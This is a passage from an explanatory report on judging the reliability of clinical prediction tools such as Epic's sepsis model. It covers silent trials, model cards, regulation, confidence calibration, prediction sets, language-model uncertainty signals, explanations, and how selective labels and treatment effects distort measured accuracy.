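The second version did better than the first at every site, and its AUROC was in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The table still shows why each hospital needs its own figures. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, yet its alerts there were right less often than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. A hospital that copied Emory's cut-off of 37 could also miss many cases, because a higher cut-off misses more and one of 14 already missed 40% at Michigan.

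These results leave out some of the patients who matter most. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The alerts were also already live, and a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics. An alert could therefore be counted as correct partly because it had prompted staff to do both. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. All four sites had adjusted the model to their own data, so the study did not measure how well it works without that step.

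A tool's measured accuracy also depends on whether alerts are counted per patient or per score. At Emory, 25% of flagged patients had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 4% of individual scores above the cut-off came within four hours before sepsis. The per-patient figure suits a decision to put someone on a watchlist, while the per-score figure is more relevant to deciding whether to call a doctor now.

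According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first. A nurse who reads that "the Epic sepsis model" has improved would need to know which version her hospital runs.

### Silent trials

A silent trial tests the tool where staff will use it, with the equipment and data feeds it will depend on. Staff do not see the output, so it cannot influence treatment or the outcomes researchers use to judge it. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one that caught a complete failure.

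Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery to relieve an obstruction. On a random fifth of the original dataset, it had an AUROC of 0.90, caught 92% of obstructed kidneys and correctly classed 69% of the others as unobstructed. When the team then ran it silently on new patients at the clinic, the AUROC fell to 0.50. The model now classed every kidney as obstructed, so its catch rate rose to 100%, which on its own would have looked like an improvement.

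The new patients were younger, and a different proportion of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped. The main cause was the image file format, which had changed from JPEG to PNG. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the model's AUROC rose to 0.85. They retrained it with the new cases and ran a second silent trial, in which its AUROC reached 0.91. A clinician looking at the ultrasound would have had no reason to suspect the file format, and a random split of the old data could not have revealed the problem.

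*DEPLOYR*, a paper on running models inside live medical records, describes two other faults that silent running can uncover: broken connections to the data, and test groups that researchers selected using information unavailable at the time of prediction. A hypothetical example of the second fault is a ward tool tested only on patients who stayed at least three days, because nobody knows on the day of an alert how long the patient will stay.

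Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's model silently across the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, for almost six months in 2024, covering 198,494 encounters. They compared its scores with three established definitions of sepsis: one common in research, one used for US hospital quality reporting, and one used to track sepsis rates for public health. At a cut-off that balanced missed cases against false alarms, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis under the research definition, but only 6.8% did under the quality-reporting definition and 5.9% under the public-health one. If the threshold for acting were a 10% chance of sepsis, the average alert would meet it under the research definition but not under the other two.

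The headline AUROC also depended on including many patients whom a ward nurse would never see. It was 0.89 under the research definition across all encounters, but about two-thirds of these were emergency visits after which the patient went home. For people admitted from the emergency department, it was 0.75. It is easier to separate the very sick from the mildly ill than to rank patients who are all ill enough to need a bed.

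Dutta and colleagues also warn that the model's scores, which run from 0 to 100, are not probabilities. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, and no cut-off produced alerts that were right more than half the time. An operator who sees "60" without this explanation could easily overestimate the risk.

Many silent trials provide less information than this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most trials reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the output against what clinicians on site found to be true, and they reported relatively little about how staff would work with the tool. A silent trial cannot measure whether operators will follow the right alerts, because operators don't see the alerts during the trial.

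Some hospitals skip silent testing or cannot do it. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them locally. They also note that their own four sites could not switch off their alerts for a silent comparison because patient care depended on the alerts. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals at least run such tools silently before using them. Researchers at the University of Adelaide want silent trials to become mandatory, in *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

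### What the documents contain and who sees them

Test results reach most hospitals as documents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard format called the model card, a short document that states a model's intended uses, the data used to evaluate it, and its performance for different groups and conditions. In 2020 Sendak and colleagues adapted the idea for clinicians with a one-page "Model Facts" label for Sepsis Watch, a sepsis tool at Duke University's hospital. The label describes what the model predicts, how it performed in validation, how to use it and when not to. A similar label for the ward tool would help the nurse only if it gave the share of correct alerts on her own ward, because she should respond differently if 29.6% of alerts are correct than if 7.5% are.

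Epic describes its models in "model briefs". Dutta and colleagues say that full details of the sepsis model's development are available to Epic's customers, and Patel and colleagues note that reading the briefs requires institutional access. The customer is the hospital, so a nurse will benefit only if someone there has read the brief and passed on the relevant part.

The US federal health department certifies electronic health-record software. Since the start of 2025, its rules have required certified developers that supply predictive tools to give users access to 31 "source attributes". These include the tool's intended use, uses the developer cautions against, details of its training data, and the results of any external validation. In December 2025 the department proposed removing this requirement. Without it, a hospital that wanted the information would have to negotiate for it when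 buying the tool.

Labelling rules from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) apply only to software that counts as a medical device. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that the labelling of AI devices describe their performance and known limitations, and it included an example model card.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. These must include the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. They must also explain how people can oversee the system and interpret its output. The instructions go to the "deployer", which for the ward tool would be the hospital.

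These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as sorting emergency calls, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Even a complete document is unlikely to state what share of alerts will be correct on a particular ward. To estimate this, someone at the hospital has to combine the developer's figures with the local base rate, and preferably check the result in a silent trial.

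### How people use a stated accuracy

If an accuracy figure reaches operators, they can soon compare it with their own experience. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked members of the public to predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. They varied both the accuracy they stated in advance and the accuracy participants saw in use. They measured trust by asking about it and by counting how often participants changed their predictions to match the model's.

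Stated accuracy and observed accuracy both affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what participants then observed. A designer therefore cannot measure the effect of a label's accuracy figure before anyone has used the tool and assume it will stay the same. The participants were not experts and had little at stake, so the size of the effect may be different on a hospital ward.

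The stated and observed figures can also seem to conflict when both are correct. A nurse who has heard that the tool is 89.5% accurate may find that most of its alerts are false and conclude that the developer exaggerated. If she were told in advance that about three in ten alerts are correct, she could confirm that figure from her own experience.

Explaining a tool's accuracy more clearly may not be enough to change how people rely on it. In 2023, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju used analogies to explain an AI's accuracy to people predicting whether borrowers would repay loans (*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy Affect Human Reliance on the System*). The analogies did not help participants follow the AI when it was right and rely on themselves when it was wrong. He and colleagues suggest that participants overestimated their own ability. People need a realistic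 view of their own accuracy to use information about a tool's accuracy when choosing between its judgment and their own.

### Learning from chosen examples

Examples can show operators which cases to be suspicious of, which an overall figure cannot do. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays each, with a suggested diagnosis that was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the physicians in internal and emergency medicine misdiagnosed both cases in which the advice was wrong. With only two such cases per person, these percentages are better evidence about the groups than about any individual's tendency to be misled.

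Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but this made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses. A training course that taught only general scepticism might therefore change what operators say about a tool without changing how they use it. The damage done by wrong advice varied between cases, and was large for two X-rays that required physicians to look behind the heart and at the top of the lungs, where they often miss problems.

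Gaube and colleagues propose using a library of selected cases to introduce physicians to a tool's strengths and weaknesses, but they did not test the idea. The introductory materials that Cai and colleagues studied changed pathologists' strategies, though not necessarily for the better.

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar and colleagues used an algorithm to find groups of cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, then taught participants a rule for each group with examples. This onboarding improved accuracy by about 5% when participants looked for traffic lights in blurry images, but it brought no clear gain when they answered multiple-choice questions. Onboarding probably works best when the AI's mistakes follow a pattern that people can recognise.

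The choice of examples can also mislead nurses about how often the tool is right. A trainer on the first ward might show ten alerts, five true and five false, so that nurses can study both kinds. A nurse who takes this as a typical sample will expect half of all alerts to be right. The actual share is about three in ten on that ward and less than one in ten on the second. The trainer can avoid this by explaining that the examples are meant to show what errors look like, and by giving nurses their ward's actual figure separately.

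## Signals shown with each recommendation

The ward tool can show information about each case, such as a confidence score or a note that a reading is out of date, to help the nurse tell true alerts from false ones.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score usually comes from the same calculation that produces the advice. Logistic regression gives a probability directly. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can use the share of trees that vote for an answer or the average of the trees' probabilities. In a neural network, a final step called softmax converts the raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. None of these methods guarantees that the score matches how often the tool is right, so someone has to compare scores with outcomes to check.

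A reliability table makes this comparison. Suppose that the ward tool gives each of its 135 alerts one of three confidence scores:

| Confidence score | Alerts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75 | 9 | 12% | 8 points |
| 50% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 10 points |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 15 points |
| **Total** | 135 | 40 | 29.6% | |

With good score calibration, the first and fourth columns would match. Here the tool is overconfident in every row. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving more weight to rows with more cases:

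ECE = Σ (cases in row / all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

For the ward, this average is (75 × 8 + 40 × 10 + 20 × 15) / 135, or 9.6 percentage points. Most tools produce many scores, so analysts group them into bands, and the choice of bands affects the result. The average can also hide a large error in a small band. In this table, the widest gap is among the 20 alerts with the highest confidence, which are the ones a nurse is most likely to follow without checking.

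A perfectly calibrated score may not help the nurse tell right alerts from wrong ones. If the tool gave every alert a score of 29.6%, for example, its ECE would be zero. With a 33.3% threshold for acting, she would then act on no alerts, for a net benefit of 0. With the overconfident scores in the table, she would act on the 60 alerts marked 50% or 90%, of which 31 are right. At this threshold each false alert counts for half a true one, so the net benefit is 31 − 29/2, or 16.5. If the threshold were 10%, she would act on every alert with either kind of score, and even the alerts marked 20% would be worth acting on because they are right 12% of the time.

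The constant score lacks what Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Counting ties as half, this is 0.5 for the constant score and about 0.77 for the scores in the table. Developers can often fix poor calibration after training. Relabelling the three scores as 12%, 40% and 75% would reduce that month's ECE to zero, but the sensitivity would stay at about 0.77 because the alerts would keep the same order. Li and Steyvers point out that improving the order typically requires changing the model or its training.

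They also derive how often a person should be right when choosing between their own answer and the tool's:

accuracy = *c*[*a*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *a*[1 − Φ(*r*)], where *r* = (logit *c* − logit *a*)/*d* − *d*/2

*c* is the person's accuracy without the tool, *a* is the tool's accuracy, and *d* is the difference between the tool's average log-odds confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, in standard deviations. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and logit converts a probability to log-odds. The part that starts with *c* covers cases where the person keeps their own answer, and the rest covers cases where they take the tool's.

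If a person who is right 70% of the time uses a tool that is right 75% of the time but has a sensitivity of only 0.55, the formula gives a combined accuracy of 75%, so the person adds almost nothing. With a tool that is right 70% of the time but has a sensitivity of 0.80, it gives 79%. The less accurate tool helps more because the person can see when to ignore it. These results are upper limits for real users, since the formula assumes that people know their own accuracy and always switch at the best point. If the person has nothing to contribute, the more accurate tool is always better. Li and Steyvers tested the idea with 110 people who judged which colour was most common among moving dots, and report that greater sensitivity in the AI improved participants' decisions.

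### Similar-case track records

A similar-case track record shows how often the tool was right on past cases like the present one. To calculate it, a developer must decide which cases count as alike. The developer can group cases with similar confidence scores, which gives the "share right" column of the reliability table. With this grouping, the track record is a corrected confidence score and adds no new information about the case.

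A model's confidence in a prediction can look the same on the screen as its measured accuracy on similar cases. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) told participants that a prediction was "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". N was the model's confidence, multiplied by ten and rounded, and the researchers had not looked up any similar individuals. The message was still roughly true, because they had checked that the model's probabilities matched the outcomes.

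In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) grouped cases by their characteristics instead. They trained a random forest on survey data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. It was right for 90% of the people in its training data and 80% of new people. They then trained a single decision tree on the same training data to predict whether the forest had been right about each person. Because the forest was right nine times as often as it was wrong, they balanced the data before training the tree so that correct and incorrect predictions were equally common.

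The finished tree sorts people into end points, called leaves, by characteristics such as age, education and working hours. People in the same leaf are treated as similar. The screen showed the percentage of people in the leaf for whom the forest's prediction had been correct, such as 82.5%, under the label "AI's accuracy for similar individuals".

This method has several weaknesses. The tree was right about the forest's errors only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It also learned from the errors the forest made on its training data, which are half as common as errors on new people and may follow a different pattern. Cases the forest has never seen would be better for training the tree. The tree can compare people only by what is in the data, so it would treat two patients with the same age and vital signs as similar even if a nurse could see that one of them was confused.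 The percentage is also unreliable when a leaf has few past cases.

### Do these figures improve decisions?

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an early experiment on confidence displays, in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

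Zhang and colleagues found a more limited benefit. In their first experiment, 72 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers designed the task so that people and the AI would perform about equally well. Confidence scores helped participants trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make their final predictions more accurate. They suggest that any gain in accuracy depends on whether people know something that can make up for the AI's errors. A nurse who sees a low score on the ward knows to look for other evidence, but she may not find any.

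Behzad and colleagues compared showing a model's confidence with showing its accuracy on similar cases. They recruited 272 American adults online, about 50 for each of five groups, and asked them to predict whether 40 people earned more than $80,000. One group worked without AI. The other four saw advice from the random forest, which was right for 32 of the 40 people. One of these groups saw only the advice. The other three also saw, respectively, the model's overall accuracy of 80%, its confidence in each prediction, and its accuracy on similar individuals together with the overall 80%. All participants practised on ten cases first and learned after every decision whether they had been right.

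The table shows the average share of correct decisions. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's regression results and compare the odds of following the advice with those in the group that saw only the advice. For example, 2.0 means the odds were twice as high. "High" and "low" mean that the confidence and similar-case figures for a case were above or below 80%.

| Group | Mean score | Advice right | Advice wrong, figures low | Advice wrong, figures high |
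|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.780 | – | – | – |
| Advice only | 0.790 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advice and stated accuracy | 0.796 | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Advice and confidence | 0.825 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Advice and accuracy on similar cases | 0.815 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the people without AI, averaging about 33 correct decisions out of 40, compared with 31 for people alone and 32 for the AI alone. These groups followed right advice more often and rejected more of the wrong advice that came with a low figure, but they were also more likely to follow wrong advice that came with a high figure. These last two effects largely cancelled out, and neither signal significantly changed how often people followed wrong advice overall.

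The experimenters chose the cases so that half of the eight errors came with a misleadingly high figure. The size of the benefit depends partly on that choice, so it could be larger or smaller for a tool with a different mix of errors. The experimenters also collected the data for the group without AI separately, which makes comparisons with that group less reliable.

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) use these results in *Beyond Confidence Scores* to make recommendations for doctors' decision-support tools. They conclude that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions but the similar-case figure did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

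The data do not justify singling out the similar-case figure. The group that saw confidence scores did slightly better, with a mean of 0.825 against 0.815. The similar-case group's mean was only 0.019 higher than the stated-accuracy group's, barely more than the standard error of about 0.017, so the experiment does not clearly show that similar-case figures work better than a plain statement of accuracy.

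The claim about confident errors is even weaker. When the tool was confident but wrong, the similar-case figure nearly doubled the odds that people would follow its advice. The figure may have done less harm than the confidence score, but the difference was not significant, and people who saw neither were less likely to be misled.

A similar-case figure would be most valuable if it were low when the AI was wrongly confident. Behzad and colleagues could not test this because they selected only cases in which the two figures fell on the same side of 80%. An experiment that included cases with the figures on opposite sides would show whether a tool needs both.

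Gurney and colleagues also suggest that people learn to judge the tool through exposure rather than explanation, because participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood it better. But exposure alone cannot explain why some of the groups that worked with the AI did better than others, because all of them saw the same number of cases and received the same feedback.

### Misleading confidence

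These experiments used scores that were at least partly informative. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of confidence that is consistently too high or too low in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants chose one of three cities, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

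| Average confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

A ten-point error in the AI's confidence level, in either direction, removed roughly 40% of the AI's benefit. Only 29% of participants with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the error, and most of the others thought the confidence level was appropriate.

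Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 126 people, telling them during practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and giving them feedback after each practice task and at the end of practice. About three-quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI now recognised this. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong suggestions less often, but also rejected more of its right ones, and their overall results did not improve significantly. They came to distrust the AI's predictions as well as its confidence scores, even though the predictions were as accurate as before. This suggests that a developer who discovers a calibration error should correct the scores rather than just warn operators about them.

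Participants in *Learning to Trust* learned to correct for badly calibrated confidence through practice with feedback. Participants in the first city experiment had no feedback or warning, which may explain why most failed to notice the error. Operators who rarely find out whether the advice was right are in a similar position.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of misleading confidence. 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with suggestions labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The suggestions were right for half of the puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the researchers called the confidence calibrated, but by only 2 points where they called it miscalibrated.

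The study counted confidence as calibrated when it was high for a right suggestion or low for a wrong one. By that definition, a tool with perfect score calibration would still be miscalibrated in some cases, since one in five of its outputs with 80% confidence is wrong. The study therefore measures how much people gain when the confidence label correctly indicates whether a suggestion is right, which is closer to sensitivity than to score calibration. The two conditions also used different puzzles, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

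### Prediction sets

A prediction set shows a list of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. A radiology tool might list only pneumonia for one scan, but pneumonia, fluid and a collapsed lung for another. A shorter list means the tool has narrowed down the possibilities further. Conformal prediction, a common way to build such lists, guarantees how often they will include the right answer.

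To build lists that include the right answer 90% of the time, developers run the finished model on, for example, 1,000 past cases with known answers. For each case, they calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a high number means the model did badly. They sort the 1,000 numbers and use the 901st smallest as a cut-off. For a new case, the tool subtracts each possible answer's probability from 1 and lists the answers for which the result is at or below the cut-off. If the new cases come from the same population as the past ones, the list will include the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. This is true even for a poor model, though its lists will be longer.

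Because the guarantee is an average, a tool can meet it and still miss the cases that matter. If the ward tool listed only "will not deteriorate" for every patient, its lists would more than satisfy a 90% guarantee but miss everyone who deteriorates. Developers can avoid this by setting a separate cut-off for each outcome, though this usually produces more lists that contain both. The guarantee also does not apply separately to short lists, so a radiologist who sees a single diagnosis cannot assume that it has a 90% chance of being right. If the patients or equipment change, the guarantee may no longer hold.

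### Warnings about the input

Tools can also warn that a case is unlike their training data (an out-of-distribution warning). One method measures how far the new case is from the most similar training cases and gives a warning if that distance is greater than it is for, say, 99% of ordinary cases. Another, called evidential learning, creates artificial unusual cases and trains the model to be uncertain about them. Behzad and colleagues chose not to use evidential learning because it complicates training.

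The tool may still be right about an unusual case. With a 99% cut-off, about ten of the ward's 1,000 patients would trigger a warning each month even if nothing had changed. Most errors will occur in ordinary-looking cases, which trigger no warning. Whether a warning appears also depends on which features are used to calculate the distance. In the kidney ultrasound trial by Kwong and colleagues, a warning based on the images might have revealed the change of file format. A warning based on the patients' ages might have appeared as well, but staff would then have looked for the wrong cause.

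Input-quality flags warn of faults in the data. Simple rules can detect a missing field, an old reading, an impossible value or two sensors that disagree. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues list eight kinds of flawed information, including corrupt, incomplete, inconsistent and imprecise data. They propose that a system could show the problems with each source separately or combine them into one measure, but their position paper does not test which works better. The experiment by Blaha and colleagues with aerial images showed that people can use the number of sensors and the age of the data to decide when to wait for a better answer.

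A flag gives the nurse something specific to do, such as replacing a sensor that has slipped off a patient's finger. But it appears only if the software can detect the fault. In Allegheny County, a check for missing or impossible values could easily have passed the mistaken zeros as normal. Flags can also appear when the fault makes no difference to the advice, and a nurse who sees many of these may start to ignore them.

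### Signals from language models

Some claims in a language model's answer may be more likely to be right than others. Developers have three main ways to estimate the model's confidence. One uses the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) as it produced the text. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) averaged the logarithms of these probabilities within each word and converted the result into an uncertainty percentage. A word with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has an uncertainty of 29%. The method measures how predictable the wording was, not how likely the claim is to be true. If two phrases mean the same thing, the model may divide the probability between them, so both look uncertain.

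Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number or in words. The stated confidence is often too high, although Villavicencio and colleagues cite evidence that asking the model to reason step by step can improve it. They also describe earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. Neither phrase indicates the degree of doubt, and an operator can't tell how often answers with either phrase are right unless someone has recorded the results.

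A third method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree in meaning. If eight answers out of ten recommend the same drug, the agreement is 80%. Disagreement is a sign that the model's answer is unstable, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because a model that has learned a mistake may repeat it in all ten answers.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether people benefit from more detailed information about uncertainty. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each reasoning step, and one saw uncertain words highlighted in red. Everyone could open links in the answer or search the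 web.

Highlighting words made people agree with the AI in 73% of cases instead of 67%. Scores for each reasoning step made people less likely to open links or search the web, even though they were less confident in their own answers than people shown no uncertainty information. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard and the scores overconfident. More detail can thus make people feel that they have already examined an answer, without helping them find its errors. However, the three displays calculated and showed uncertainty differently, so the level of detail alone may not explain the results.

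Cited sources give the operator a way to check a claim rather than a probability that it is right. A model may retrieve documents and link to them, or it may generate the references along with the rest of its text. Generated references may cite documents that don't exist, and even a real document may not support the claim. Some participants in the study found broken or irrelevant links and reasonably took them as a sign that the answer was unreliable. However, a working link is evidence for the answer only after someone has read the page.

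### Explanations

An explanation describes what influenced a particular output. For images, a saliency map highlights the areas that affected the result most. For a table of patient data, a method such as LIME changes the inputs slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the original model for similar cases. A Shapley value is one input's share of the output, calculated by averaging how much the output changes when that input is added to different combinations of the others.

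None of these methods calculates the chance that the output is right. If the ward tool explains an alert by showing a low oxygen reading, the nurse learns what triggered the alert, but the explanation would look the same whether the patient was ill or the sensor had slipped. It may help her indirectly by showing her which reading to check. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, argue that saliency maps and Shapley values do not let doctors verify a prediction. A highlighted patch of lung shows which area influenced the model's prediction, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the patch is diseased.

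Zhang and colleagues found that explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on how well participants' trust followed the AI's reliability. An effect had seemed plausible because an explanation should look ambivalent when no input contributes strongly to the prediction, which might warn people to be careful. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that people were slightly more confident in their decisions with an AI than without one, but found no evidence that explanations increased their confidence further.

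Explanations can also do harm. Fregosi and colleagues describe earlier studies in which plausible explanations persuaded people that wrong advice was right, and others in which incoherent explanations led them to reject right advice. Villavicencio and colleagues report that explanations have sometimes been ineffective or increased over-reliance. But a 2023 paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Fregosi and colleagues also cite, reported that explanations can reduce over-reliance. The results are probably mixed because some explanations make errors easier to spot, while others only make the advice more convincing. Designers can test which kind they have by showing operators both right and wrong advice with explanations and comparing how often they follow each.

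## How outcomes become evidence during use

Once a tool is in use, every case it assesses could add to the evidence about its reliability. But first the hospital has to record the alert, someone has to act on it or decide not to, and the patient has to deteriorate or stay well. The alert can be counted as a success or failure only after someone establishes what happened and matches it to the alert. A gap at any step can cause the case to be left out or miscounted.

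### From an alert to a counted result

The record has to preserve what the nurse saw at the time, including the score, the input data and the software version. If the system stores only alerts, it keeps no record of the 865 patients for whom the ward tool raised none, and nobody can count the tool's misses. If each new score overwrites the last, a score that rose after a patient collapsed may later be mistaken for a warning. The US National Hurricane Center, which forecasts tropical cyclones, has a rule against a similar error. It issues forecasts every six hours and sometimes adds a special one when a storm changes suddenly. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* that the centre still scores the original forecast, so a late correction cannot improve the record.

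The record also has to show what the nurse did and when. Without times, nobody can tell whether she started treatment because of the alert or before it. An override with no recorded reason is also hard to interpret. She may have thought the alert was wrong, or she may have agreed with it and known that a doctor was on the way.

An outcome needs a time limit, because almost any patient will deteriorate eventually. Some patients leave the hospital before the time limit. If a man goes home two days after an alert and another hospital admits him to intensive care on the third day, the ward's staff will probably count the alert as false.

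Next, someone has to decide whether the patient deteriorated, which requires a definition and sometimes a test. Finally, someone has to match this finding to the alert. Six alerts before one transfer to intensive care can count as one success or as six, and allowing more time between alert and deterioration turns some false alerts into true ones. Comparing tools also requires a rule about which cases to include. Cangialosi and colleagues compare hurricane models only on forecast times for which every model produced a forecast, since a model that ran only for storms that were easy to forecast would otherwise look better than it was.

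### Truth that arrives late

Suppose an alert counts as right if the patient deteriorates within a week. Staff may learn within an hour that an alert was right, but they can't call one wrong until the week is over. If the hospital checked each of the month's 135 alerts after three days, perhaps 20 of the 40 deteriorations would have happened. Staff who counted only the settled alerts would find 20 right and none wrong, while staff who counted the unsettled ones as wrong would conclude that 15% were right. To get the true figure of 29.6%, the hospital has to leave out alerts less than a week old.

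When outcomes take longer to appear, the evidence may describe a tool that is no longer in use. Allegheny County's child-welfare tool predicts two years ahead, so the county cannot finish checking a score until two years after the call.

### Truth that nobody looks for

People usually check the true outcome more thoroughly when a tool raises an alert than when it doesn't. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the general problem, which machine-learning researchers call selective labels, where past decisions prevent anyone from observing the true outcome in some cases. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime after release. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, and *Target Recoverability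 under Selective Labels* (2026) traces that work back to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

On the first ward, suppose that someone reviews what happened to all 135 flagged patients but to only 5% of the 865 others, chosen at random. The review finds all 40 true alerts. Of the 10 misses, it finds half of one on average. The tool therefore seems to have caught 40 of 40.5 deteriorations:

| | All patients | Reviewed patients only |
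|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations the tool caught | 80% | 98.8% |
| Other patients it wrongly flagged | 10% | 69% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Share of silences that were right | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The last two rows are correct because each covers only alerts or only silences, and the reviewers saw either all of that group or a random sample of it. The first two rows combine the groups, but the reviewed patients include far too few silences. The 98.8% appears in both the first and last rows by coincidence.

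If the hospital knows that it reviewed one silence in 20, it can correct the error by counting each reviewed silence 20 times. The half a miss that reviewers find in a month, on average, then counts as 10, and the estimated catch rate returns to 80%. But one month is too short for a reliable estimate. In about three months out of five, the reviewers would find no misses and estimate a catch rate of 100%. If they found one, they would count it as 20 and estimate 67%. Over a year they would find about 6 of 120 misses, and given chance variation, a count of 6 is compatible with a catch rate anywhere from about 65% to 92%.

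The correction also fails if staff choose which silent cases to review. Nurses who reviewed the 43 patients they were most worried about might find 4 of the 10 misses, and multiplying by 20 would give an estimate of 80. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with decision-makers, such as judges, who see information that the algorithm lacks, so the cases they select differ from the rest in ways the data do not show. According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), nobody can calculate a model's average error from selectively observed outcomes without further assumptions.

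One such assumption is that experts who agree are right. If experienced staff would consistently decide a certain kind of case the same way, their shared decision can stand in for the missing outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests this idea in simulations of a child-maltreatment hotline, where outcomes are visible only for the calls that staff investigate. Combining expert agreement with observed outcomes gave the best predictions in all settings but one, which the paper identifies as the method's failure mode. A tool whose reliability is measured this way can never prove better than the staff in cases where the staff agree.

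Misses are easier to find on the ward because the hospital records deaths and transfers to intensive care whether or not there was an alert. Linking those records to the tool's log would reveal most of the misses. Missed cases of sepsis, cancer and child abuse are harder to find because someone has to test or investigate before there is any outcome to link.

### Warnings that change the outcome

When nurses act on an alert, they are trying to prevent the event that would show the alert was correct. If treatment on the first ward prevents three-quarters of the 40 deteriorations among the 135 flagged patients, only 10 of those patients still deteriorate, and the share of alerts that seem right falls from 29.6% to 7.4%. The tool's apparent catch rate also falls, from 80% to 50%, because the 10 misses remain while 30 of the 40 successes disappear. On the second ward, 7.5% of alerts seem right,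 so a tool that helps to prevent 30 emergencies a month can have nearly the same figure as a tool whose alerts are not worth acting on. If a manager switched off the first ward's tool because of these figures, the emergencies would return.

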